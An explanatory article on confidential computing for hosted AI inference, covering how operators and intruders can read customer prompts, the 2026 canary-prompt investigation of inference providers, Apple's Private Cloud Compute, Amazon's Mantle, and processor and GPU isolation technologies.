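# Confidential computing for hosted AI inference and verifiable limits on operator access

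## What the operator of a hosted AI service can see

Confidential computing is a family of hardware and software techniques for processing data on a machine whose owner cannot read that data. In artificial intelligence, it is used for hosted inference, where a customer sends text (a prompt) over the network to a language model on someone else's computers and receives a response. Much AI use takes this form because large models need accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs), that few customers own.

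In an ordinary hosted service, the operator can read whatever the customer sends. The operator is anyone who runs the service or its machines, including staff, contractors and any intruder who has taken over their accounts. Most services restrict this access by policy. Confidential computing replaces part of that policy with technical limits that a customer can check from outside. Following a single prompt through a service without these limits shows roughly how much access they need to block.

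### The companies behind one request

Up to four kinds of company may handle a prompt. The model developer trains the model. The service operator runs the inference engine, the program that loads the model and turns prompts into responses. The cloud host owns the physical machines and rents them out. A reseller passes the customer's request to one of several service operators, usually chosen for price or speed. One firm often fills more than one of these roles. A developer that publishes its model's parameters (an "open-weight" model) need not take part in serving it.

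OpenRouter is a large reseller of this kind. It offers more than 600 models from more than 80 providers through one interface, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). It handles roughly 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

### The path of a prompt

The customer's device encrypts the prompt with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. TLS protects the prompt only as far as the machine at the other end of the connection. If the customer uses a reseller, that machine belongs to the reseller, whose software decrypts the prompt, picks a provider and opens a new TLS connection to it. An administrator of the reseller's server can switch on request logging and keep a copy of the prompt. Administrators at every company further along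 the chain can do the same, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, points out.

The prompt reaches a load balancer at the edge of the service operator's network, which spreads incoming requests over many servers. Load balancers commonly end the TLS session, so they hold the prompt in memory as plain text. A network engineer can read it through request logs or a traffic capture. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the design document for its AI cloud, mentions the risk of a load balancer recording thousands of requests in full while engineers troubleshoot a fault.

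A scheduler then puts the request in a queue, groups it with requests from other customers and assigns the batch to a machine. Staff who administer the queue can list its contents. Engineers also use traces, which are records of how long a request spent at each stage. A trace contains the prompt if a developer chose to attach it.

On the assigned machine, the inference engine splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. Anyone with the model's vocabulary list can turn the numbers back into words. An engineer with a remote shell (a command line on a distant machine, often opened through the program SSH) can attach a debugger to the engine, copy its memory to a file, or restart it with more detailed logging.

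The engine next copies the tokens into the accelerator's memory, where the model converts them into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. For each token and layer, the engine stores two of these lists, a key and a value, in the key-value cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new word of the response. Operators often keep the cache for a while after the response ends, because the next request usually includes the whole conversation so far. Some move it to ordinary memory or disk to free space on the accelerator. An administrator who controls the host and the accelerator's driver can copy the cache.

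The cache can also expose one customer's text to another. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) cites research on prompts that leaked through shared caches. It also describes a subtler fault, in which entries left over from one user's medical-record request affect a later user's response even though every memory access is valid.

The service operator's software runs on top of a hypervisor, which the cloud host uses to divide a physical server into virtual machines. On ordinary hardware, the hypervisor can access each virtual machine's memory, so the cloud host's administrators can take a snapshot of that memory and find the prompt in it without an account on the service operator's systems.

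Copies also leave the machine in telemetry, which consists of the logs, metrics, traces and crash reports it sends out about its own operation. A crash report may include a section of memory containing several customers' prompts. Telemetry usually goes to separate systems, where different staff can search it long after the request has ended. Apple warns that a new software version may add routine logging that accidentally captures user data, and that outside researchers would have no way to notice. In the same document, Apple notes that ransomware groups target administrators' credentials because emergency access to a live service exposes so much at once.

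### Why encryption leaves the prompt readable

Operators already encrypt data in transit between machines and at rest on disk, but neither protects data during computation. A server with an encrypted disk has to hold the disk's key while it runs, so an administrator who logs in sees the files unencrypted. A messaging service can forward encrypted messages without decrypting them, but a language model has to multiply its parameters by numbers that represent the actual words of the prompt. For this reason, Apple ruled out complete end-to-end encryption for its AI cloud, though it uses this encryption for messaging.

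Cryptographers have ways to compute on data without decrypting it. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers, and the customer decrypts the result to get the same answer the unencrypted numbers would have given. Multi-party computation splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to several servers, which compute jointly; none of them learns the input unless enough of them collude. Both methods work well for addition and multiplication but poorly for the other functions inside a language model, which homomorphic schemes usually approximate with polynomials and multi-party protocols compute over many rounds of messages. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) ran a seven-billion-parameter model under multi-party computation and needed about five minutes per token. An ordinary service produces tens of tokens a second, so this is on the order of ten thousand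 times slower, and the leading models are much larger. The figure is three years old and protocols have improved since, but the private inference services that Kang and Miller discuss all rely on hardware isolation instead.

### Three kinds of assurance

When a customer cannot hide a prompt from the machine that processes it, the most common assurance about what happens to it there is a contractual promise. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request, and Kang lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Fireworks AI and MiniMax among the companies that offer it. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for buyers, describes ZDR as one name for several separate promises, each with its own conditions. At Fireworks AI, for example, the account-wide ZDR setting is off by default. Turning it on blocks new jobs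 that require storage but leaves earlier batch files in place until the customer deletes them, according to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026). ZDR covers only storage, so an operator could keep this promise while an engineer watched live prompts in a debugger.

Internal technical barriers go further. The operator might remove remote shells from its machines, require two people to approve emergency access, or strip text out of logs before they leave the server. These measures stop careless staff and slow intruders. But the customer has only the operator's word that they exist, and the operator can remove them in the next software release.

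With a barrier that outsiders can check, the customer's own software tests the machine at the other end before sending anything. Apple's design has two separate requirements: technology must enforce the guarantees, and researchers must be able to confirm that the software in production is the software they inspected.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of computation that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, so the host's software cannot read its memory. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for these protections to hold.

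A measurement is a cryptographic hash that identifies the software or configuration loaded on a machine. Remote attestation gives a distant party a signed report of those measurements, rooted in the machine's hardware. The report identifies the software but does not show that the software behaves well. Kang notes that an attested program could return the right answer and still write the prompt to a log on the untrusted host. In November 2026, Phala, a provider that runs only TEE-based inference, disclosed that an attacker could read requests even though the hardware worked as designed.

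### The canary campaign of 2026

Customers rarely get to test a contractual promise, but HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, found a way to do so on a large scale. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports on about two million prompts that the Dragos team sent to widely used AI services between July and November.

Every prompt contained fake secrets, or canaries. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), these included access keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, SSH passwords, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, and Dragos controlled the systems where anyone would try to use it. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts with full logging. If somebody used a key, Dragos knew that somebody had read that prompt and which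 model, reseller and privacy setting were involved.

The team also mapped the chain of companies behind each service. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains the two methods. Some requests included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address and the time. Others were slightly malformed, and each reseller wrapped its own error message around the one from the company behind it, which revealed the order of the companies in the chain. Dragos traced about two thousand routes this way, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify.

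The most serious finding was theft from three hosting providers, none of which knew of it until Dragos told them. The earliest case dated from mid-July. In the largest, an attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, and those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the attacker tried some keys within hours, searched for more credentials and attempted to add new user accounts. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag, which Moore wrote "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

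In the largest theft, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. From this, Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies adds that a retention setting could not have protected those requests if it took effect only after that point. No provider has confirmed Dragos's inference.

Other leaks did not involve a break-in. On an open marketplace for inference, sellers offered models at the lowest price, turned on request logging and collected the prompts. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into a login on a Dragos server. Dragos also found a reseller that forwarded some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace without telling them.

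A Chinese AI lab, which Moore's post doesn't name, fetched the web addresses planted in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "zero data retention" or "no data collection". The same scraper also fetched addresses from prompts sent to American hosts that resell the lab's models. Someone posted one planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt was sent, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

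Rašić described the affair as providers going back on a promise rather than as a security breach. That fits the marketplace sellers and perhaps the lab, but not the three hosts, where intruders took the data without the provider's knowledge. Such a theft can expose customers' data even when the company intends to keep its ZDR promise.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, announced that the company had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from ZDR eligibility. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. The company did not list the 125 endpoints, and it had removed some only as a precaution. It said that the tests had shown no breach of its own systems. The removed endpoints included some running models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. According to the Korean news report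 *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), OpenRouter had emailed customers to warn that third parties might have read prompts to these models. Somebody had opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests.

On 24 November, MiniMax explained that its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The affected requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as ZDR. MiniMax said it had turned the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It also said it had found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the opened addresses. Two days later, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in which Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that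 had exposed data despite users' opt-outs.

If MiniMax is also the lab in Moore's post, its account explains the automatic fetching but not the workplace chat. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link and concluded that whoever shared it had a stored copy of the full prompt, though a log of web addresses would have been enough. Either way, part of a customer's request was still available to staff weeks later. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat every secret they had sent as exposed.

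The case of Notion and Fireworks AI came to light separately, through an ordinary intrusion. Notion, which sells workspace software, used Fireworks, which runs open-weight models as a service, for some of its AI features. Fireworks used development machines that a cloud provider ran for it. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an attacker attacked the cloud provider on 23 October and reached Fireworks' machines a day later.

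Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the timeline from the customer's side. On 2 November Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which proved to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks the day after. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customer data too, and two days later it confirmed the final dataset. It contained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label linking them to an author or company.

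Fireworks had promised by contract to retain nothing, but Notion wrote that it learned during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used." Notion was a large customer with its own security staff, yet it discovered this only because a thief had found the data first.

### What canaries cannot show

A canary planted in a prompt, such as a link, exposes a reader only if the reader acts on it. An engineer who looks at the prompt in a debugger doesn't trigger it, and neither does a company that stores prompts for years without opening the link. An untriggered canary is therefore weak evidence that a provider keeps its promises.

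The canaries cannot measure how much real customer data leaked. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied genuine requests, since the three providers handled those alongside the bait, and this inference is reasonable. When a route includes an unidentified system, it is hard to say who was at fault, because that system may have leaked the data rather than the provider the customer chose. A thief, an employee or an automatic scanner may have fetched a given link, and Dragos also recorded large American providers fetching links after requests.

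Outsiders cannot fully match the findings to companies, because Dragos has not named the three breached hosts, OpenRouter has not named the three providers it dropped, and neither has said whether these are the same companies. Miller, relying on a social media post, writes that the dropped providers are "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Some of the leaks lasted months. OpenRouter plans to run similar tests continuously, which should catch future leaks sooner, although a canary can reveal a leak only after somebody has read the prompt.

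## Removing shells, debuggers and general logging from the machine

Canary prompts can reveal that somebody read a request, but only after the fact. An operator can act earlier by stripping the machines that process requests of the interfaces that can be used to read them. An ordinary server has many of these interfaces because the people who run it need to find faults quickly. They are forms of privileged access, a term for any interface that lets a person or tool inspect or change a running machine beyond its normal service.

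### The tools on an ordinary server

Administrators usually enter a server through a remote shell such as SSH, which they use for anything from restarting a program to copying the inference engine's memory. A session manager offers a similar command line through a small program on the server that connects outward to the cloud host's control service, so closing the SSH port does not block it. A serial console is a text connection that works even when the network is down. Engineers use it to rescue machines that fail to start, and anyone with access to it can often boot the machine into a recovery mode with full administrator rights. An operator can replace all of these with a management interface that accepts only a fixed list of commands, such as "stop taking requests" or "install this signed release", and never returns the contents of memory.

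A debugger pauses a program and displays its variables, which in an inference engine include the prompt. Developers can instead run it on a test machine that never receives customers' requests. A profiler measures where a program spends its time by sampling which function is running, and some also record the data passed to each function. Timers built into the engine for fixed stages, such as queueing and tokenization, give much of the same timing information without recording the data.

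A crash dump copies a program's memory to a file when the program fails. The operator can switch dumps off and send out only a code for the type of failure and where in the program it happened. General logging lets any part of a program write any line of text, and programmers tend to log whatever helps them, including the request that caused an error. A safer system permits only records whose fields the developers declared in advance, with no free text.

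Some tools change what the machine runs. An intruder can use a package installer to download a shell that the operator deleted. Operators can do without the installer by building a disk image elsewhere and replacing the whole image at each update. Just-in-time (JIT) compilers produce machine instructions while a program is running. Inference engines use them to generate fast routines for a particular accelerator, but they need memory that a program can write to and then execute, which an attacker also needs to run injected code. Developers can instead compile the routines beforehand and include them in the image.

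The inference engine's administrative routes are easy to overlook because they are web addresses on the same server that answers prompts. Engineers use them to load new model parameters, start a profiler or change the logging level without a restart. In some engines, one of these routes turns on logging of full requests, so an operator could still log users' prompts after removing every shell. To prevent this, the operator can build the engine without these routes and fix the settings they control in the image.

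### Why deletion is stronger than restriction

Most companies keep shells, debuggers and general logging on their machines and restrict who may use them. Apple argues that even well-designed restrictions are hard to enforce once somebody has access. For instance, an administrator who backs up a failing server during an outage may accidentally copy user data.

Log redaction on Apple's Macs shows how easily a restriction can be reversed. The system log normally shows the word "private" in place of sensitive values, but those values still pass through the logging system, and a setting determines whether they appear. Apple's *Recording Private Data in the System Log* explains that installing a configuration profile is enough to reveal them, and warns developers never to do this on a system they care about. *Friday Magic* (2026), a post on the Eclectic Light Company's Mac blog, prints a log line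 with an app's name and location hidden, followed by the same line with both restored.

Nobody can turn a deleted tool back on with a setting or unlock it with a password. Someone who steals an administrator's credentials can do only what the remaining management interface allows.

This protection lasts only as long as nobody can add software to the machine. Operators therefore remove these tools and also use code signing, in which the operating system checks a cryptographic signature on each program and refuses to run any that the operator has not approved. The checks have to start at power-on, since an altered operating system could skip them. In secure boot, each startup stage verifies the next before handing over control. An immutable image also prevents anything on the running machine from changing the system files.

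Code can still get in by less obvious routes. A signed interpreter for a language such as Python will run unsigned scripts unless the operator restricts it. Model files can carry code too. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's commentary on Apple's design, notes that the company's researchers have published attacks on machine-learning software as it runs since 2021. Several exploit pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions that the computer executes when it opens the file. One swaps a model's parameters while the model is loading. An attacker who finds a memory error may not need new code, because they can get the same result by running fragments of approved programs in an unintended order.

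Code signing also leaves a lot of power with whoever holds the signing key. A company that has removed the shell can later sign a release that includes one, and every machine will accept it. Signing therefore keeps out intruders and individual employees but does not restrict the company itself. To hold the company to its commitments, customers need to know which release a machine is running, which is the purpose of remote attestation.

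### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips and a reduced version of the iPhone and Mac operating systems. One of its core requirements is "no privileged runtime access". The servers, which Apple calls nodes, must have no interface that would let staff bypass the privacy guarantees, even during a severe outage. Staff must also be unable to widen their access while a node is running, for example by loading more software.

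Each node has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside the main chip, which loads a trust cache, a list of all the code that may run on the node. Apple signs the list and approves it for that specific node, and nobody can change it while the node is running. This also rules out JIT compilation. Apple gives model files the same integrity protection as programs, which should stop an intruder from swapping in a malicious model but would not stop Apple from signing one.

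PCC nodes have no shell or debugging tools, and they cannot enter Developer Mode, the setting that enables development tools on an iPhone. Apple built replacement monitoring tools that give its engineers a small, fixed set of operational metrics. PCC has no general-purpose logging, and only logs whose structure Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave a node. Apple has released the source code of splunkloggingd, which filters a node's outgoing logs, as part of the research programme described in its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

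PCC is also designed for stateless processing, meaning that it keeps no data from a request once the user has the response. The inference process deletes the request's data when it finishes. If a faulty program writes a prompt to disk anyway, the prompt goes to an encrypted data volume. The Secure Enclave generates new random keys for this volume at every reboot and never saves them, so a restart makes everything on it permanently unreadable.

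Deleted data often stays in memory until something overwrites it, because the program only marks the space as free. PCC periodically replaces the processes that handle user data, along with their memory. Apple used Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors, for the parts that control and distribute inference. The first processing of each request happens in its own address space, so an attacker who exploits a bug there still has to break into the rest of the node.

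Cryptography guarantees that a reboot erases the data volume, but deletion after each response depends on software working correctly. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* and add that no cryptographic protocol can force a node to forget a request. They reverse-engineered the part of PCC that runs on users' devices and tested how the live service responded to altered requests.

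In one test, researchers overwrote the signature on a token that accompanies each request. Apple's published source code checks this signature, yet the service accepted the request. The flaw did not expose anyone's prompt, and a sender still needed a second, valid token. But anyone relying on the source code would have assumed the check was active.

A PCC node's behaviour also depends on settings that Apple can change while the node is running. The table of contents in the July 2026 revision of Apple's PCC security guide lists a chapter on this runtime configuration and an appendix on the services that read it, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents. Settings give staff far less freedom than a shell, but researchers must study them as well as the programs to know what a node can do. The revised guide also covers an agent for longer conversations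 that keeps limited state between requests, so PCC no longer treats every request as entirely separate.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the ban on privileged access still applies, and that it covers the host's software as well as the virtual machine that processes the prompt. Inference software shared by several requests restarts after a short time. A separate confidential virtual machine, cut off from outside input, holds the keys. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

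### How metrics can reveal a prompt

Engineers who have no logs depend on metrics, the figures that a machine reports at regular intervals. Some of these figures can reveal information about a customer's input. If someone suspects a customer of uploading one of a hundred known contracts, each of a different length, an exact count of 18,442 input tokens could be enough to identify the contract.

Error messages are riskier, because a program that cannot parse a request often quotes the part it failed on. A message such as "unexpected value 'HIV-positive' in field 3" puts a piece of the prompt into the telemetry system. Rare labels cause a subtler leak. If only one employee at a company writes in Faroese, a count of requests by language shows when that employee used the service, whereas a count covering a million requests in English reveals nothing about any one person.

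Operators can reduce these leaks by reporting lengths in broad ranges, using numbered error codes and merging small groups into "other". Customers can also cause leaks. AWS's *Data protection* warns them to keep confidential information out of tags and name fields because it may end up in billing or diagnostic logs.

All this assumes that the program reporting the metrics can be trusted. A compromised program could disguise parts of a prompt as performance figures. A metric that can take any 64-bit value carries eight bytes per report, so one report every ten seconds could leak 2,880 bytes an hour, about a page of text. A free-text label could leak the whole prompt at once. Google accounts for this risk in Encrypted Zone (still in developer preview), a system for running untrusted programs inside a protected environment.

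In Encrypted Zone, a separate component called the enforcer intercepts every metric before it leaves. It checks the metric against a policy that developers wrote in advance and removes undeclared names and any attribute whose value is not in a small permitted set. An attribute with eight possible values can carry at most three bits per report. Google does not describe a similar limit on the metrics' numeric values, so a patient attacker might still get some data out unless the operator also rounds those values or reports them less often.

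Operators of Encrypted Zone can profile the enforcer but cannot profile the protected program or dump its memory. The preview still has one open channel because the plain text that programs print by default, as output and error messages, bypasses the enforcer. Google plans to either disable this channel in the production version or require a visible "break glass" event before anyone can read it.

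### A latency fault at night

In a hypothetical example of how the work changes, an alarm wakes an engineer at 2:40 a.m. because a service that normally starts its responses within a second is taking eight seconds to start some of them.

With a shell, the engineer logs in to a slow machine and finds the main processor fully busy while the GPU sits idle. A profiler traces the delay to the tokenizer, the code that splits text into tokens. To see which text is causing it, the engineer turns on request logging for five minutes and collects 3,000 prompts. The slow ones all contain long runs of spaces, pasted from spreadsheets, which the latest version of the tokenizer handles badly. The engineer copies a few to a laptop to confirm this, then restores the previous version, and the service recovers after 50 minutes. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the 3,000 prompts are now in a log system that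 many other employees can search, and a few are also on a laptop.

Without a shell, the engineer starts from the metrics that developers chose in advance. A chart of time spent in each stage points to tokenization. Another chart, broken down by software release, traces the problem to the tenth of machines that received a new release that evening. The engineer uses the management interface to stop sending requests to those machines and reinstall the previous release. The service recovers after 15 minutes, although nobody knows the cause yet.

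In the morning, a developer runs the faulty release on a test machine with a debugger and feeds it artificial prompts of many lengths, languages and layouts. Several hours later, one of them, an imitation spreadsheet, reproduces the delay. The developer adds it to the tests for future releases and proposes a new metric for the tokenizer, which must pass a privacy review before it goes into the next image.

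The operator without a shell did well here because the fault came with a new release. If customers had instead started sending an unusual kind of text to unchanged machines, there would have been no release to roll back, and no metric would have shown what the slow prompts had in common. The engineer could have added machines or cut off requests that ran too long, but might never have found the cause.

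### What diagnosis loses

AWS has given up some ability to debug servers in its Nitro System, the custom hardware and hypervisor that run its virtual machines. Staff can maintain a Nitro server only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS acknowledges that, as a result, staff occasionally cannot debug a subtle fault on the affected machine and have to reproduce it with the customer, at the customer's request.

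Operators can make up for part of the loss by changing how they release and test software. In a staged rollout, a new release goes to a few machines first, which limits the damage from a fault and leaves healthy machines for comparison, as in the night-time example. Operators can also run synthetic requests around the clock, which engineers may read freely because they come from no customer. But these requests cover only situations that somebody thought of, and real users create others.

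Research-mode machines run the production software with inspection tools added. Apple's Virtual Research Environment runs PCC's software on an ordinary Mac, where outside researchers can modify and debug it. For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple has also promised researchers access to live nodes in research mode. Research-mode machines are useful for investigating faults in the program's logic, but less useful for faults that appear only under heavy load or on one ageing server. They must never receive customers' requests, so a customer's device needs a way to tell them apart from production machines.

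An operator could keep emergency access for the faults that remain. Staff might need two approvals to use it, and each use might leave a public record, much like the event that Google plans. The record would discourage casual use, but staff with this access could still read prompts, and so could an intruder who had taken over their accounts. Apple's rule allows no such exception, so its engineers can restart or replace a failing node but cannot look inside it.

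### Amazon's Mantle

PCC serves Apple's own features on Apple devices. Amazon has used similar methods in Bedrock, an AWS service through which businesses rent models from many developers. Bedrock runs on an inference engine called Mantle. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a December 2025 post by the engine's lead engineer, states that AWS deliberately left out every technical means for its staff to access customer data.

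No part of Mantle has SSH, AWS Session Manager or serial consoles. Staff manage it through automation and restricted interfaces, and it accepts only software updates that AWS has signed and verified. It processes prompts in an immutable environment. NitroTPM supplies signed measurements of the software in the services that handle prompts and model parameters. It is a virtual version of the security chip that records measurements as a computer starts.

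Mantle runs on the Nitro hypervisor, which AWS built without a shell, an SSH server, a networking stack or a general file system. AWS says its staff have no way to read a virtual machine's memory on Nitro.

AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* now applies the claim to every Bedrock model, because both of Bedrock's endpoints run on Mantle. Model developers have no access either. They give their software to AWS, which copies it into accounts they cannot enter. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff cannot access the machines that run Claude there.

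AWS's account of Mantle is much shorter than Apple's of PCC. It covers interactive access and updates but not crash dumps, profilers, administrative routes or the contents of internal logs. Mantle also has to support a commercial service, which involves keeping records. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint* (2026) explains that since August 2026 customers have been able to attribute the cost of requests through that endpoint to individual users and roles. Bedrock is also not stateless by default. Unless the customer selects zero data retention, one of its interfaces stores responses so that the customer can continue a conversation later.

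### What a Bedrock customer can check

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, "zero operator access" is "subject to" the monitoring of certain models for misuse. AWS's *Data retention* states that to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, most customers must let AWS keep their prompts and responses for up to 30 days and let its staff review them. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits this review to traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, but *Data retention* allows it for any request.

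When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic. The security research firm Securosis complained about this at the time, and AWS has since stopped the sharing. Many other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, do not require retention. Mantle's machines may well have no shell in all these cases, but AWS staff can still read prompts sent to the Fable models because the service stores copies for them.

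For the models without this exception, AWS's post does not mention any attestation report, reference measurement or software image that a customer can obtain to confirm that Mantle's machines run the software AWS describes. AWS uses attestation inside Mantle, but the customer's software opens an ordinary TLS connection to a Bedrock address and receives a response, which would look the same to the customer if AWS engineers had shell access to the machines.

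Outside assessors provide some assurance instead. AWS engaged the security firm NCC Group in late 2022 to review the design of the Nitro System (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). The firm found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims, but it relied largely on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's own documents, and did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware or the software on the Nitro cards. AWS presents the findings as independent confirmation that its staff cannot log in to a Nitro host, which suggests a broader review than the one NCC Group carried out. The review also took place about three years before AWS described Mantle.

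AWS (2026) announced US government security approvals, including FedRAMP High, for several models that run on Mantle in its government regions. These approvals required a serious examination, but a customer still has to trust the assessors' findings and assume that nothing important has changed since.

AWS does sell the tools for a stronger check. AWS (2025) introduced attestation for EC2 instances, its rented virtual machines, and acknowledged that customers previously could shut out their own administrators but could not verify that a given machine was set up that way. The customer builds a machine image that allows no interactive access and, during the build, computes its reference measurement with a utility described in AWS's *Attestable AMIs*. NitroTPM later reports the measurement of the running machine, and anyone with the reference value can compare the two. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance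 attestation* says the owner can use this to prove to a third party that the machine is isolated. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own EC2 instances can therefore give its users evidence that AWS does not give Bedrock users.

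## Sealing the processor and the accelerator against the host, and what it costs

Removing shells and debuggers protects a prompt from people who log in to the machine that processes it, but not from the hypervisor underneath. AWS says its hypervisor gives staff no way to read a virtual machine's memory, but customers have to trust that claim. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and blocks the hypervisor's access, whatever software the cloud host installs, so the customer depends on the processor's maker rather than on the cloud host.

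### How the processor shuts out the hypervisor

Intel's version of this technology is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

In both, each confidential virtual machine has its own encryption key, which the processor never reveals to the host's software. A circuit in the processor encrypts data as it is written to memory and decrypts it as it is read back. Programs inside the virtual machine read the decrypted data, so they need no changes. A hypervisor that reads the same memory gets ciphertext or a fixed pattern, depending on the processor.

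Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering with memory, because the hypervisor decides which physical memory each of the virtual machine's addresses refers to. It manages memory in blocks called pages, usually four kilobytes each. Without reading a page, the hypervisor could replace it with an older copy or point an address at a different page. A program that checked whether logging was off might then read an outdated setting.

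AMD prevents this with the reverse map table, which records which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory and at which address. The hypervisor assigns pages, but the virtual machine has to accept each one before using it, and the processor checks the table on later accesses. If the hypervisor changes an assignment, the virtual machine's next access causes a fault instead of returning the wrong data.

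Intel signs the TDX module, a small program that runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor. The module maintains the address tables for private memory and a record of each page's owner. To add or remove a page, the hypervisor must call the module, which checks the request against that record.

The processor's registers also need protection, since they hold the values it is working on, such as a few characters of a prompt or part of a key. On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor can read and change a virtual machine's registers whenever it takes control, for instance to give another customer a turn. Under TDX, the module saves the registers to encrypted memory and clears them before the hypervisor takes control. Under SEV-SNP, the processor saves them to an encrypted area. When the virtual machine needs something from the hypervisor, software inside the virtual machine chooses which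 values to hand over.

AMD added these protections in stages. The original SEV encrypted only memory, a later version covered the registers, and SEV-SNP introduced the page checks. Product pages do not always make the version clear. Google Cloud's *release notes*, for example, list "AMD SEV" for a machine type that has one Nvidia GPU and entered preview in June 2026.

Because a completely sealed virtual machine could not receive a prompt, its software marks some memory pages as shared. The hypervisor and attached devices can read and write these pages, so anything confidential that passes through them needs separate encryption.

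### Extending the protection to an Nvidia GPU

A confidential virtual machine would have to send the prompt to an ordinary GPU unencrypted. Nvidia therefore added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100. In this mode, circuits on the GPU stop the host from reading or writing a protected region of the GPU's memory, which holds the model, the prompt and the key-value cache.

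The GPU's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and opens a session with the GPU through SPDM, a standard protocol that devices use to identify themselves and agree on keys. After the driver checks the GPU's certificate and signed report, the two share keys that the host never sees. They use these keys to encrypt data and commands on PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. The cipher, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message so the receiver can detect and reject altered messages.

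*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory. It relies instead on blocking access to the memory chips, which sit in the same package as the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this memory, but they had no Blackwell GPU to test.

The H100 also lacks encryption on NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs. H100s in confidential mode therefore have to exchange data through the host, which is much slower. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Google Cloud confirms that Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers combines Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX.

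### A prompt's path through the buffers

Suppose a customer sends a 2,000-token prompt to a confidential virtual machine with one GPU, and the TLS session ends inside that virtual machine. The network card writes the incoming packets to a shared page, where TLS still protects them. The virtual machine's operating system copies the packets to private memory, and a program there decrypts them, so the prompt is readable only inside the virtual machine.

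The inference engine converts the text into 2,000 token numbers, about eight kilobytes of data. The GPU has no access to the private memory that holds them, so the driver encrypts them and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that both the driver and the GPU can access. The GPU copies the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the numbers into its protected memory. The engine's commands travel over an encrypted channel to a small control processor on the GPU.

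Asad and Grunseid observed these copies on a B200, a Blackwell GPU. While the GPU sent 8.25 gibibytes to the virtual machine, the driver called its decryption routine 17,505 times, on about 517 kilobytes each time, the size of one bounce buffer. The driver uses only one processor core per GPU for this work, and adding threads did not speed it up.

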